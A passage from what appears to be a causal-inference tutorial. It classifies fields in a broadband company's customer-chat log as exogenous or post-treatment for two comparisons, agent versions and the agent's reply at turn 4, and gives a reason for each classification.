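The table applies the procedure to the broadband company's log. In the second column, the treatment is the version, which the company assigns by coin flip before a customer's first chat. In the third, the treatment is the agent's reply at turn 4. Each label applies only to the treatment in its column. Unless the company randomises the reply, the analyst also has to adjust for any exogenous field that influenced both the reply and the rating.

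| Field | Comparing versions | Comparing replies at turn 4 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract start date | Exogenous | Exogenous | It was fixed before the chat. |
| Chats in the month before the trial | Exogenous | Exogenous | They preceded both choices. If customers chose their version, M-bias is possible but usually small. |
| Difficulty, labelled from the first message | Exogenous | Exogenous | The customer wrote first. This fails for versions if their greetings differ. |
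| Outage, recorded by network equipment | Exogenous | Exogenous | The agent doesn't cause outages, including those after turn 4. |
| Last device used | Post-treatment | Post-treatment | The agent may send the customer to the router. The first device is safe. |
| Account details the agent looked up at turn 2 | Post-treatment | Exogenous | The version decides what to look up, but the details were in the context before turn 4. |
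| Frustration at turn 3 | Post-treatment | Exogenous | The version helped to cause it at turn 2. The reply at turn 4 came later. |
| Length of the reply at turn 4 | Post-treatment | Part of the treatment | Holding it fixed changes which replies the analyst is comparing. |
| Tone of the customer's message at turn 5 | Post-treatment | Post-treatment | The customer is reacting to the agent. |
| Total number of turns | Post-treatment | Post-treatment | Either choice can shorten or prolong the rest of the chat. |
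| Problem resolved | Post-treatment | Post-treatment | The agent affects it, and so does the difficulty of the problem. |
| Difficulty, graded from the full transcript | Post-treatment | Post-treatment | The grade depends partly on how the agent handled the task. |
| Whether the customer left a rating | Post-treatment | Post-treatment | Keeping only raters conditions on it, even if it is in no regression. |
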